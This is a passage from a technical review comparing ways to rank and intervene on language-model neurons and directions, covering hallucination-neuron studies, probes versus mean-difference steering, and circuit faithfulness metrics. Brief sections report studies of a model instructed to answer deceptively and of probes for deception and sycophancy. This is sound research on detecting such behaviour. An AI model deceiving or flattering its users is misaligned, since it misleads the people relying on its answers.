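| TriviaQA | 10 | 1 | 0.00029 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 2 | 0.00018 |
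| NQ-Open | 4 | 0 | 0.00005 |

The overlap on BioASQ is almost 11,000 times the chance level, and two random sets of eight would share two or more neurons only about once in 77 million tries. The zero overlap on NQ-Open is little evidence either way, because four neurons are too few to reveal weak agreement.

However, the overlap expected by chance among all 348,160 neurons is easy to exceed, because most neurons probably carry little information about hallucination and any method that uses the labels will avoid them. If both probes chose ten neurons at random from the same pool of 100 informative ones, they would share 10²/100 = 1 neuron on average, as on TriviaQA. For sets of eight, an overlap of two corresponds to a pool of 32. The results are therefore consistent with both probes finding the same few dozen or hundred neurons but ranking them differently.

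Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. On TriviaQA, L1 selections from different resamples have a Jaccard overlap of 0.47, which means they share about six neurons out of ten, while L1 and L2 selections from the same data share one. Changing the dataset also made less difference than changing the penalty, since the L1 sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons.

The sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open share no neurons, yet the NQ-Open probe detected hallucinations on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809. Two probes can evidently get much the same information from different neurons. Only a few neurons appeared in more than one set. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was in the L1 sets for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and in the BioASQ set for MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. Cavus and colleagues did not ablate it on its own.

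### Does suppressing the selected neurons reduce hallucination?

For the fourth test, Cavus and colleagues zeroed or doubled the activations of the L1-selected neurons and measured the share of 500 held-out questions that the model answered correctly. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Model and dataset | Neurons changed | Unmodified model | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
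|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 7 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Both falls after zeroing were statistically significant by McNemar's test, which compares how many answers change from right to wrong with how many change from wrong to right. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. But the test compares the zeroed model with the unmodified model, not with the random-neuron control.

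On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with the selected neurons and by 1.4 points with random ones, a difference of five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with the selected neurons but rose 1.8 points above that of the unmodified model with random ones. Random sets can therefore change accuracy about as much as the selected sets do.

The direction of the change is also a problem, because suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should not lower accuracy. It should make the model answer correctly more often, which would raise accuracy, or decline to answer more often. Cavus and colleagues count refusals as incorrect, so extra refusals would leave accuracy unchanged if the model declined only questions it would otherwise get wrong.

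The over-compliance hypothesis could explain a fall in accuracy under suppression, since a less compliant model might decline some questions it would have guessed correctly. We would then expect more refusals, but accuracy alone can't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly on both datasets. Because accuracy fell under both interventions, the effect looks more like a general disturbance than control over hallucination.

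The selection rule may have contributed to this result. Cavus and colleagues count every neuron with a non-zero weight, while Gao and colleagues count only those with a positive weight. A neuron with a negative weight contributes more when the answer is correct, other things being equal. If such a neuron helps produce correct answers, removing it could lower accuracy. Cavus and colleagues also fixed the penalty strength in advance, without the check on TriviaQA performance that Gao and colleagues used.

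The study shows that the L1 and L2 penalties pick different neurons, but not which choice has more effect on the model, because the researchers never ablated the top neurons from the L2 probe. Their TriviaQA overlap results also come from a separate run that selected ten neurons, not the nine they zeroed.

### Transfer to other kinds of questions

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained L1 probes on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia questions, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgments and finding vulnerabilities in code. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on new examples of the task each was trained on, and 0.563 on the other five tasks, which is not far above guessing. The gap ranged from 0.160 to 0.294 across the five models.

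This seems to conflict with the transfer that Gao et al. and Cavus et al. found. However, those two studies tested transfer between sets of factual questions with short answers, while Vaddi and Vaddi tested it between tasks with quite different answer formats. Their best transfer was between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. They suggest this is because both subjects depend on structured reasoning. But law and science were also the only two tasks with multiple-choice questions, so the probes may have learned something about how the model chooses an option.

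Format could also explain why some probes did much worse than guessing on a new task. In Nemotron 4B, a probe trained on code and tested on moral judgments had an AUROC of 0.210. Both tasks have two possible answers. If a model's mistakes are mostly a wrong "yes" in one task and a wrong "no" in the other, a probe that detects "yes" will tend to give higher scores to mistakes in the first task and to correct answers in the second. The test sets were also small, with 66 examples in this case and as few as 26 in another.

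The selected neurons were about as unstable as those in the study by Cavus and colleagues. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each probe with five random seeds, the sets of selected neurons had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467 (range 0.351 to 0.640).

They then scaled the highest-scoring neurons in three of the models and measured the rate of wrong answers on 200 held-out questions per task. Setting the neurons' activations to zero raised this rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven more wrong answers in 3,600. Tripling the activations lowered it by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons had practically no effect. This experiment tests more directly than the compliance tests whether the neurons cause hallucinations, and they found no effect in either direction.

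The three studies use the name H-Neurons, but they differ at almost every step:

| | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a hallucination in training | Ten wrong answers out of ten, with no refusals | No correct answer out of ten, with refusals counted as incorrect | Any wrong answer, including on classification tasks |
| CETT | Length of the neuron's term divided by the length of the MLP output | Same as Gao and colleagues | Activation times the length of the output vector, with its sign and without the division |
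| Neurons counted | Positive weights | Non-zero weights | Non-zero weights |
| Number of neurons | About 35 in Gemma 3 4B | 4 to 10 in Gemma 3 4B | 55 to 171 in the examples they give |
| Outcome of the intervention | Compliance on four tests | Accuracy on factual questions | Rate of wrong answers |
| Random neurons in the intervention | None reported | Yes, but with no significance test against them | Yes |
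| Result | Compliance generally rises with α | Accuracy falls slightly | No significant change |

Both Cavus and colleagues and Gao and colleagues keep only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers, although Cavus and colleagues describe their labels as stricter. A more important difference is that Cavus and colleagues would label a question as hallucinated if the model declined it all ten times, so their probe may partly detect refusals. That would also make any effect on compliance harder to detect, because refusing is the opposite of going along with the prompt.

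The first two studies can be compared directly on Gemma 3 4B and TriviaQA. Cavus and colleagues selected ten neurons and Gao and colleagues selected 35, so the Jaccard overlap between the two sets is at most 10/35, or 0.29. Two L1 probes with different settings can therefore select quite different sets of neurons, even without switching to a dense ranking.

The intervention results don't strictly contradict one another, because the experiments measured different outcomes. H-Neurons might affect how readily a model goes along with a prompt without changing how often it gets trivia questions wrong. To check this, researchers would need to intervene on the same set of neurons and measure both compliance and accuracy, with random neurons as a control for both.

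### Changing how activity is measured

A ranking can also change when the penalty and the data stay the same. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to medical questions in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each neuron by how well its activity alone separates right from wrong answers, rather than fitting one probe to all the neurons. This gives a dense, label-based ranking. They worked within one layer of each model, the one where a probe best detected wrong answers.

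They ranked the neurons once by CETT and once by what they call the raw activation, which is only the first factor, f(x·gᵢ), of a gated neuron's activation. Probes based on the two measures had AUROCs that were usually within 0.003 of each other. But the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 0.010 to 0.042), compared with about 0.2 expected by chance in layers of this size. The top-500 lists shared 45 to 70 neurons, about three to four times the chance level.

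Rankings can therefore produce almost disjoint sets of neurons without L1 and L2 penalties. When many neurons carry overlapping information, a small change in the score can reorder the top of the list without affecting detection much.

Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted an L1 probe to each layer. These probes kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons per layer (roughly 15% to 27%), compared with the 4 to 10 neurons that Cavus and colleagues found in a whole model. The amount of data is one likely reason for the difference, since each model had about 21,000 labelled answers, but penalty strength and features also matter.

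Random sets did well here too. A set of 500 random neurons from the layer gave an AUROC of 0.807 in BioMistral 7B and 0.859 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with best results of 0.808 and 0.863. Selecting neurons helped mainly for sets of fewer than about 50.

Steering the neurons with the highest CETT scores changed the output by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, narrowly included zero. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering after correction for multiple tests. Some combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers in the test data, too few to detect a modest effect, but the null result also held on datasets with more wrong answers.

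### A more stable selection and made-up citations

The best evidence that suppressing such neurons can improve accuracy comes from Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), who tried to correct the instability of L1 in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5 32B to list academic papers from memory and checked five parts of each citation: the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). For each part, they fitted an elastic net to the neurons' CETT values on 20 random halves of the data, then kept the neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and had positive weights. This left 30 to 224 neurons for each part, out of about 1.77 million.

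The table shows the percentage of correct entries when they suppressed the neurons selected for that part, or the same number of random neurons:

| Part of the citation | Unmodified model | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

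Titles and authors improved by more than six points, as the hypothesis predicts. Years and venues got worse, and DOIs hardly changed. The selected neurons did better than random neurons on four of the five parts (p = 0.062). With only five pairs, the test has little power.

Each condition covered only about 100 citations, so an improvement of 6.5 points is six or seven titles. In the random control, zeroing at most a few hundred of the 1.77 million neurons lowered title accuracy by more than 16 points, which is surprising because random neurons had far smaller effects in the other studies. Either this task is unusually sensitive, or the measurements are noisy enough to account for much of the apparent improvement.

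Changing the neurons selected for one citation field also affected other fields. Suppressing the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, while suppressing the year neurons lowered it to 46.5%. Multiplying the title neurons by four cut title accuracy to 4.7%, author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which suggests that it disrupted citations in general. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

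Chen and colleagues also didn't suppress neurons chosen by a plain L1 probe or a dense ranking, so we don't know whether their results depended on the elastic net and stability selection. None of these hallucination studies ablated a sparse set and a dense set of the same size in the same model on the same questions.

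## Do neurons that predict a property also change the output when altered?

In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov compared three label-based rankings by how well the top-ranked neurons predict a property and how much changing those neurons alters the model's output. They used M-BERT and XLM-R, older multilingual models that predict missing words from the text on both sides instead of generating text from left to right. Their "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of a word's representation after a given layer.

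Their rankings came from:

- activation difference
- the average absolute weights of a linear probe, which Fan and colleagues describe as using the elastic net
- a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that activations are normally distributed. The ranking starts with the dimension that predicts best alone, then repeatedly adds the one that helps the classifier most.

The experiments covered nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as gender and tense, and layers 2, 7 and 12. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 combinations for each model.

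### Good classifiers and good rankings

The accuracy of a probe trained on a ranking's top k dimensions is a biased test of that ranking if a similar probe produced it. To separate the quality of the classifier from the quality of the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov trained both the linear and the Gaussian classifier on dimensions from all three rankings, from the same rankings in reverse order, and from a random order.

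In almost half of the combinations, accuracy was highest with the top-ranked dimensions, lower with random ones and lowest with the bottom-ranked ones, regardless of the classifier and ranking. In the rest, the choice of classifier sometimes affected accuracy more than the choice of dimensions. The Gaussian classifier could be more accurate with random or even bottom-ranked dimensions than the linear probe was with its own top-ranked ones. In other cases the linear probe had the same advantage, because few of the useful dimensions were normally distributed, so the Gaussian classifier fitted them badly.

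Some of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy probably came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov tested for this with a control task that gives each word a random label, which a classifier can learn only by memorising. They subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one. Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the difference was always smaller for the Gaussian classifier than for the linear probe.

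The Gaussian ranking predicted best for small sets of dimensions. Even the linear probe was more accurate with a few dimensions from the Gaussian ranking than with the same number from the probe's own ranking, though the probe's ranking did better for larger sets. Activation difference usually predicted less accurately than both, so a researcher who looked only at prediction would have had little reason to choose it.

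### Shifting activations towards another class

In the intervention tests, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top k dimensions, ran the remaining layers and checked which word the model predicted. A change from "makes" to "made" shows that the intervention altered tense and little else. A change to "prepared" also alters the meaning, and a change to "make" doesn't produce the past tense. They therefore measured how often the new word had the correct lemma (dictionary form) but the wrong value of the attribute. The tests covered only English, Spanish and French, with 24 combinations per model, because they required software that could analyse the predicted words.

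Zero ablation barely distinguished the rankings. In most cases, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without increasing the error rate. When they zeroed more, the model produced common words such as "and", and eventually punctuation, rather than the same word with a different tense or gender. In some cases, zeroing the bottom-ranked dimensions worked better than zeroing the top-ranked ones. One likely reason is that the researchers didn't hide the words from the model, so it only had to reproduce a word it could see. The remaining dimensions probably carried enough information for that.

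They had more success shifting the activations towards another class:

new aᵢ = aᵢ + αᵢ(μᵢ,target − μᵢ,current)

Here the two μ values are dimension i's average activations for words of the target class and of the current class. The factor αᵢ falls from 8 for the top-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Suppose a dimension averages 5.0 for masculine words and 4.5 for feminine ones. Zeroing it gives a value typical of neither class. Shifting it with αᵢ = 8 moves a feminine word's activation from 4.5 to 8.5, far past the masculine average.

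In layer 2 of M-BERT, shifting the 50 dimensions ranked highest by activation difference changed the gender of 37% of Spanish words while keeping the lemma. Zeroing the same dimensions did this for 0%. The table gives this percentage for each ranking at the point where changing more dimensions no longer raised it much, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

| M-BERT | Activation difference | Linear probe | Gaussian classifier |
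|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 37% (50) | 29% (50) | 25% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 33% (30) | 29% (50) | 31% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 35% (60) | 26% (130) | 16% (110) |
| English tense, layer 2 | 38% (30) | 39% (60) | 26% (150) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 34% (30) | 37% (50) | 34% (70) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 46% (30) | 51% (60) | 41% (120) |

When neurons were altered, the ranking methods placed in largely the reverse of their order in the probing tests. In 19 of the 24 M-BERT combinations, altering neurons chosen by activation difference changed the attribute more often than altering those chosen by the linear probe. Activation difference also needed fewer dimensions in 20 of the 24. The Gaussian ranking never beat activation difference.

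Activation difference's advantage over the linear probe was much less clear in XLM-R, where it won 11 comparisons, lost eight and tied five. English tense was an exception to this advantage, as the linear probe's ranking won in all three tested layers of M-BERT, XLM-R and an English-only version of BERT. The gap was one point in layer 2 of M-BERT, but in layer 7 of XLM-R the linear probe led by 34% to 9%.

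All three rankings did better than a random one under the shift, and the bottom-ranked dimensions had no effect. The model is therefore more likely to use dimensions that encode an attribute, but the ranking that best predicts the attribute from a few dimensions isn't the one that changes the output most.

### Does the shift favour activation difference?

The shift changes dimension i by αᵢ times its activation difference. Ranking by activation difference therefore selects the dimensions that the shift moves furthest and gives them the largest αᵢ. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking can produce a larger total change with the same number of dimensions.

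For example, suppose two dimensions have the same effect on the output per unit of change, but their activation differences are 2 and 0.5. With a factor of 8, the shift moves them by 16 and 4, so the first appears four times as important. In the four-neuron example, the shift wouldn't move neuron C, because its activation difference is zero. The test would show no effect from C even in the second model, whose output depends on it.

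But shifting a dimension, even a long way, changes the output only if the output depends on that dimension. Neuron D has the largest activation difference of the four, yet shifting it doesn't change the output. The experiment is therefore evidence that the output depends on at least some of the dimensions that activation difference selects, but weaker evidence that the output is more sensitive to them than to the dimensions the linear probe selects.

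This may be fair if we want to know which dimensions carry the model's distinction between masculine and feminine words, since a dimension that hardly differs between them should count for less. But a factor of 8 goes well beyond the natural difference. A more even comparison would give each set the same total change, or adjust the strength of the change until each set caused the same number of unrelated errors.

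Activation difference caused more errors overall. In the Spanish gender example, the model predicted the wrong word 49% of the time, and 12 percentage points of that came from other kinds of error. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the ranking also selects dimensions that the model uses for other attributes. Larger changes to the activations could also cause these other errors.

The cases where the linear probe does better are more informative because the test is biased against it. In layer 12 of XLM-R, both rankings needed 50 dimensions for English tense, so the total change to the linear probe's set can't have been larger than the change to activation difference's set. Altering the probe's set still changed the tense of 35% of words, compared with 19% for activation difference. At least in this case, the probe's weights identified influential dimensions that activation difference ranked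 too low.

### Agreement between ranking methods

Fan and colleagues compared rankings without altering any neurons. They reasoned that neurons selected by several methods are more likely to be informative, so they scored each method by how well its top 10, 30 and 50 neurons agreed with those of the other methods. They tested the three methods above as well as an L1 probe, an L2 probe and IoU, which measures how closely a neuron's strongest activations coincide with occurrences of a concept. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, and the concepts included parts of speech.

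For parts of speech in BERT, activation difference had the highest average Jaccard overlap with the other methods (0.27), followed by the elastic net (0.26), L1 (0.24), L2 (0.18), IoU (0.16) and the Gaussian classifier (0.09). Random rankings scored 0.02. In pairwise comparisons, activation difference overlapped by up to 66% with the elastic net and 55% with L1. The sets that Antverg and Belinkov shifted may therefore have shared many dimensions, in which case the different results would come from the remaining dimensions and the ranking order.

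The L1 probe's sparse selection agreed much more with the dense ranking by activation difference than with the L2 probe, whose overlap with any other method was at most 29%. However, Fan and colleagues fixed the strength of both penalties, and the overlap may depend on that choice. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the Jaccard overlap between the top 30 features of a penalised logistic probe and those of an unpenalised one fell from 0.62 to 0.43 to 0.07 as the penalty increased.

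Voting can identify a method that selects unusual neurons and filter out some errors specific to one method. But all six methods are label-based, so even a unanimous vote can't show that the output depends on a neuron. The methods also aren't independent, since three are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalty. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby", and that a method that finds a different but valid set of neurons would score badly.

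Of the three methods, activation difference came first, the elastic net second and the Gaussian classifier last in both the voting and the M-BERT interventions. The matching order is suggestive, but the shift's bias toward large activation differences could account for some of it.

### Directions

Most of the evidence from newer models concerns steering, which means adding a vector, or direction, to the residual stream to change the output. A direction has one entry per dimension. Sorting the entries of the mean-difference vector by size gives the activation-difference ranking, and sorting a probe's weights gives the probe ranking. Steering experiments are therefore relevant to rankings, but they change all the dimensions at once rather than a selected few.

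In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compared the two directions in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model read a statement about the meaning of a Spanish word and labelled it true or false. They added each direction to the model's representation of a false statement, or subtracted it from that of a true one. A score of 0 means adding or subtracting the direction had no effect on the label, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did unaltered true ones, or the reverse.

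| Directions trained on statements about cities and their negations | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, false to true | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 13B, true to false | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 70B, false to true | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 70B, true to false | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Across four training sets of true and false statements, the mean difference had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons. Logistic regression had the larger effect in the other two, both in the 70B model when turning true statements into false ones. The mean difference's advantage was much larger in the smaller model.

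This comparison has a problem similar to the one with the shift. The researchers scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The length of the logistic direction is therefore the length of the mean difference times the cosine similarity between the two. If the similarity is 0.3, roughly the median for the Llama 3.1 8B probes described earlier, the logistic direction is only 30% as long as the mean difference.

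The similarity varies widely between studies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found averages of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The 0.80 came from the model in which honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate. When the similarity is close to 1, the choice of method makes little difference.

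Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for the size of the push. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B with a family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), scaled to length 1

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean vectors of the two classes, Σ is the within-class covariance of the activations and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for correlated and noisy activations, as a probe does. As λ grows, it approaches the mean difference. The researchers compared directions at strengths chosen so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same KL divergence.

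The best directions for detection had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, directions close to the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Judging by side effects on unrelated text, a smaller intervention can't explain that gap.

For sentiment, however, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two had a 27% to 56% larger effect. That gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering.

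In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) also found that the best method depends on the behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations in unfamiliar data, while the mean difference was better at steering. For sycophancy, the mean difference was best at detection, and a logistic probe that learns which tokens to weight most was best at steering. The replies in the sycophancy data differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over all the words to compute the mean-difference steering direction may have diluted the signal.

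The effect of steering also depended on which output was measured. Steering with the mean difference made the model much more likely to label ordinary conversations as high-stakes. When the model wrote its own replies under steering, another model rated how strongly they showed high-stakes behaviour, and the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

### Individual units in newer studies

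Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare label-based rankings by intervening on the MLP neurons of current models. The H-Neuron interventions described earlier each compare one set of selected neurons with random neurons or with the unmodified model. Other studies use different units or measure a different output.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used an L1 probe to select 53 to 92 of 9,216 dimensions that distinguish machine-written from human-written text. Replacing the selected dimensions with their average values lowered the accuracy of a separate L2 probe by at most 0.11 percentage points, about as little as replacing random ones. But giving them values from other texts changed the L2 probe's classification of human-written text 10 to 16 times as often as doing the same with random dimensions. The selected dimensions therefore influenced the L2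 probe's output but were not necessary for its accuracy, because thousands of others carried similar information. Both tests measure a probe's output, so they show what information the dimensions encode, but not whether BERT uses it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* measured how Gemma 2 9B answered true-or-false questions when instructed to answer deceptively. It used 16,384 sparse-autoencoder directions in one layer of the model. The researchers started from a single truth probe and selected 16 directions in two ways. For the dense ranking, they scored each direction by how closely it aligned with the probe's weights. For the sparse selection, they trained a mask with an L1 penalty to find a small set of directions that could reproduce the probe's output, which also depends on how active each direction is. Neither method used the model's answers.

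The two sets shared only three directions. Ablating the mask's set reversed the model's answer for 17.6% of statements, compared with 6.1% for the dense set and 0.8% for random directions. Removing the probe's entire direction from the residual stream reversed 18.1%, so the mask's 16 directions had nearly the same effect. Alignment with the probe does not measure how active a direction is, and ablating an inactive one changes nothing. The mask's advantage may therefore come from using activations rather than from being sparse. A dense score that multiplied alignment by activation would help distinguish between these explanations.

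## Do gradient scores, activation scores or learned masks find the neurons that matter under ablation?

Output-based methods choose neurons by their effect on the output, so they should do well under ablation. But they can disagree with one another, and researchers sometimes train a mask with the same intervention later used to evaluate it.

### Eight scores in the same search

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores in Llama 3.1 8B, but they didn't directly ablate the top neurons from each ranking. Instead, each score served as the first step in a search for groups of neurons that recur across prompts:

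1. For each of about a million prompts, the score selects the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. A graph links neurons that appear together in these selections unusually often, given how often each appears on its own.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into groups, and the researchers keep those with 2 to 128 neurons.
4. Ablation tests check whether a group accounts for the model's prediction on a prompt.

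The tests zero activations at the last token and measure the KL divergence from the original prediction. A group passes on a prompt if three conditions hold for the same set of layers:

- Removing the group gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Keeping the group and removing the other MLP neurons gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Removing all the MLP neurons, including the group, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

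The last condition excludes layers that affect the prediction so little that keeping any group would preserve it. Whenever the researchers remove whole layers, they keep a small fixed set of neurons that rank in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. A group can pass using as few as one of its layers.

The table shows the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one of the first 10,000 groups passed. The other two scores, which multiply the activation by the gradient of a different target, reached 8.88% and 8.74%, as given earlier.

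| Score used in the first step | Share of prompts with a passing group |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Leaving out the gradient reduces coverage by almost three quarters, and leaving out the activation reduces it by more than a third. This makes sense, since the effect of zeroing a neuron depends on both.

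None of these scores involves training, so none could have been fitted to the tests. But the tests measure the effect of zero ablation, which activation times gradient estimates, so that score may have had an advantage.

The researchers shuffled the groups to measure how many prompts would pass without meaningful grouping. They took the groups found with activation times gradient, kept those that passed on at least one prompt, and swapped neurons between groups within each layer. The new groups had the same sizes and layers as the originals. Coverage fell from 9.94% to 2.91%, so most of it depends on which neurons share a group.

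All three activation scores did slightly worse than this baseline, but this doesn't show that they are worse than choosing neurons at random, because the shuffled groups still consist of neurons that activation times gradient ranked highly. Some of those neurons may pass the tests alone. In one group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shuffling moves such a neuron to another group, where it can still pass the tests in its own layer.

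The comparison uses the same model, test prompts, number of neurons selected per layer and test thresholds for every score. But the score determines which neurons are selected, which neurons the graph links, and which prompts the researchers use to test each group, because they test a group only on prompts where at least one member is in the top five. A score could therefore do badly even if its top neurons matter, for example if different neurons come first on similar prompts and the graph never links them. The experiment is good evidence about which score works best in this search, but weaker evidence about which best ranks neurons for a single prompt.

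About 90% of prompts had no passing group with any of the scores. In the main experiment, searching with ten million prompts raised coverage only to 10.3%. Shilov and colleagues point out that failing to find a group doesn't show that none exists. The remaining predictions might also depend on more than 128 neurons, or on combinations too rare for the graph to detect.

### Recovering known arithmetic neurons

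Shilov and colleagues also checked the ranking against neurons that another team had identified. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that take part in base-10 addition, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays. They used interventions to learn which directions in the model's activations carry the calculation, then picked the neurons whose output vectors align with those directions.

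Shilov and colleagues averaged activation times gradient over 256 prompts of each type and took the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons:

| Type of question | Known neurons in the top 40 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 20 of 26 | 76.9% |
| Months | 13 of 16 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 | 93.3% |

Forty random neurons from the layer would include about 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so finding 17 is more than 200 times the chance level. The score used no information about arithmetic beyond the choice of prompts.

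At least half of each top 40 was not on the reference list, but those neurons aren't necessarily errors. The list covers only one layer, and it came from the alignment of output vectors, not from ablating neurons one by one, so it may leave out neurons that affect the answer in other ways. The check shows that two quite different output-based methods agree on many neurons, but not that either has found all the neurons that matter.

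### Integrated gradients and RelP on verb agreement

A more direct test is to keep the top k neurons, ablate the rest and measure how the output changes. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence patterns, from simple ones such as "The parents" to ones with a second noun between subject and verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the resulting sets on 40 new pairs.

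They call a selected set a circuit, and judge it by two numbers based on the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms:

faithfulness = (m_keep − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_remove − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the original logit difference, m_none is its value with every neuron ablated, m_keep is its value with only the circuit intact, and m_remove is its value with only the circuit ablated. All ablations are mean ablations.

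Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient, and completeness measures whether it is necessary. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if the original logit difference is 4 and ablating everything lowers it to 0, a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 if the difference is 3.8 with only the circuit intact, and a completeness of 0.05 if the difference is 0.2 with only the circuit ablated. This use of "completeness" is unrelated to the property of integrated gradients with the same name.

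With RelP scores, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four patterns. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, although it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. Each neuron counts separately at each token position, so 200 is less than 0.01% of the about 2.75 million candidates in a six-token prompt.

The two methods differ only in how they score neurons, since both use the same prompts, candidate neurons, logit difference and ablation, and neither involves training. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the original sentences instead of pairs, using zero as the baseline for both scores. This was true whether they tested the circuits with mean ablation or zero ablation.

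The neurons found for one sentence pattern also make sense for the task. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit chosen with integrated gradients for sentences like the one about the secretaries. At the subject noun, the highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the middle layers and related to whether nouns are singular or plural. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the top neurons were mostly in the last few layers, where several related to the verb's form.

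They also tested high-scoring neurons from their case study on state capitals. From the 257 neurons selected for the Dallas question, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters. Scaling the neurons in a cluster changed the model's top prediction for five of the six. For example, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of another state. But the researchers chose a scaling factor between −4 and 4 for each cluster, so the results show that these neurons can change the answer but don't measure how much the answer normally depends on them.

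One neuron in the "say a capital" cluster had a more general effect. Scaling it by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

### Dense scores can disagree with one another

RelP and integrated gradients are both dense, output-based scores, but they ranked neurons differently enough to need different numbers of neurons. The gap between dense scores can be much larger for other parts of a model. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. There, the methods rank connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not neurons.

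The benchmark averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. In Llama 3.1, RelP and attribution patching tied for the best average, at 0.08. Integrated gradients scored 0.10 when it varied the model's inputs and 0.16 when it varied activations, and a random ranking scored 0.74. RelP therefore improved on attribution patching for whole MLP outputs in GPT-2, but not on this average for connections in Llama.

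Arora, Acharya and colleagues used the same benchmark to rank whole attention heads and MLP blocks in four models. They kept the top k components, gave the others their values from a paired prompt with a different answer, and used two measures:

- **CPR** is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A circuit that always preserves the original logit difference exactly would score about 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.25.
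- **Compactness** is the share of prompts on which the original answer still beats the other prompt's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. It gives small circuits much more weight than CPR does.

The table shows averages over 12 combinations of model and task.

| Score | CPR | Compactness |
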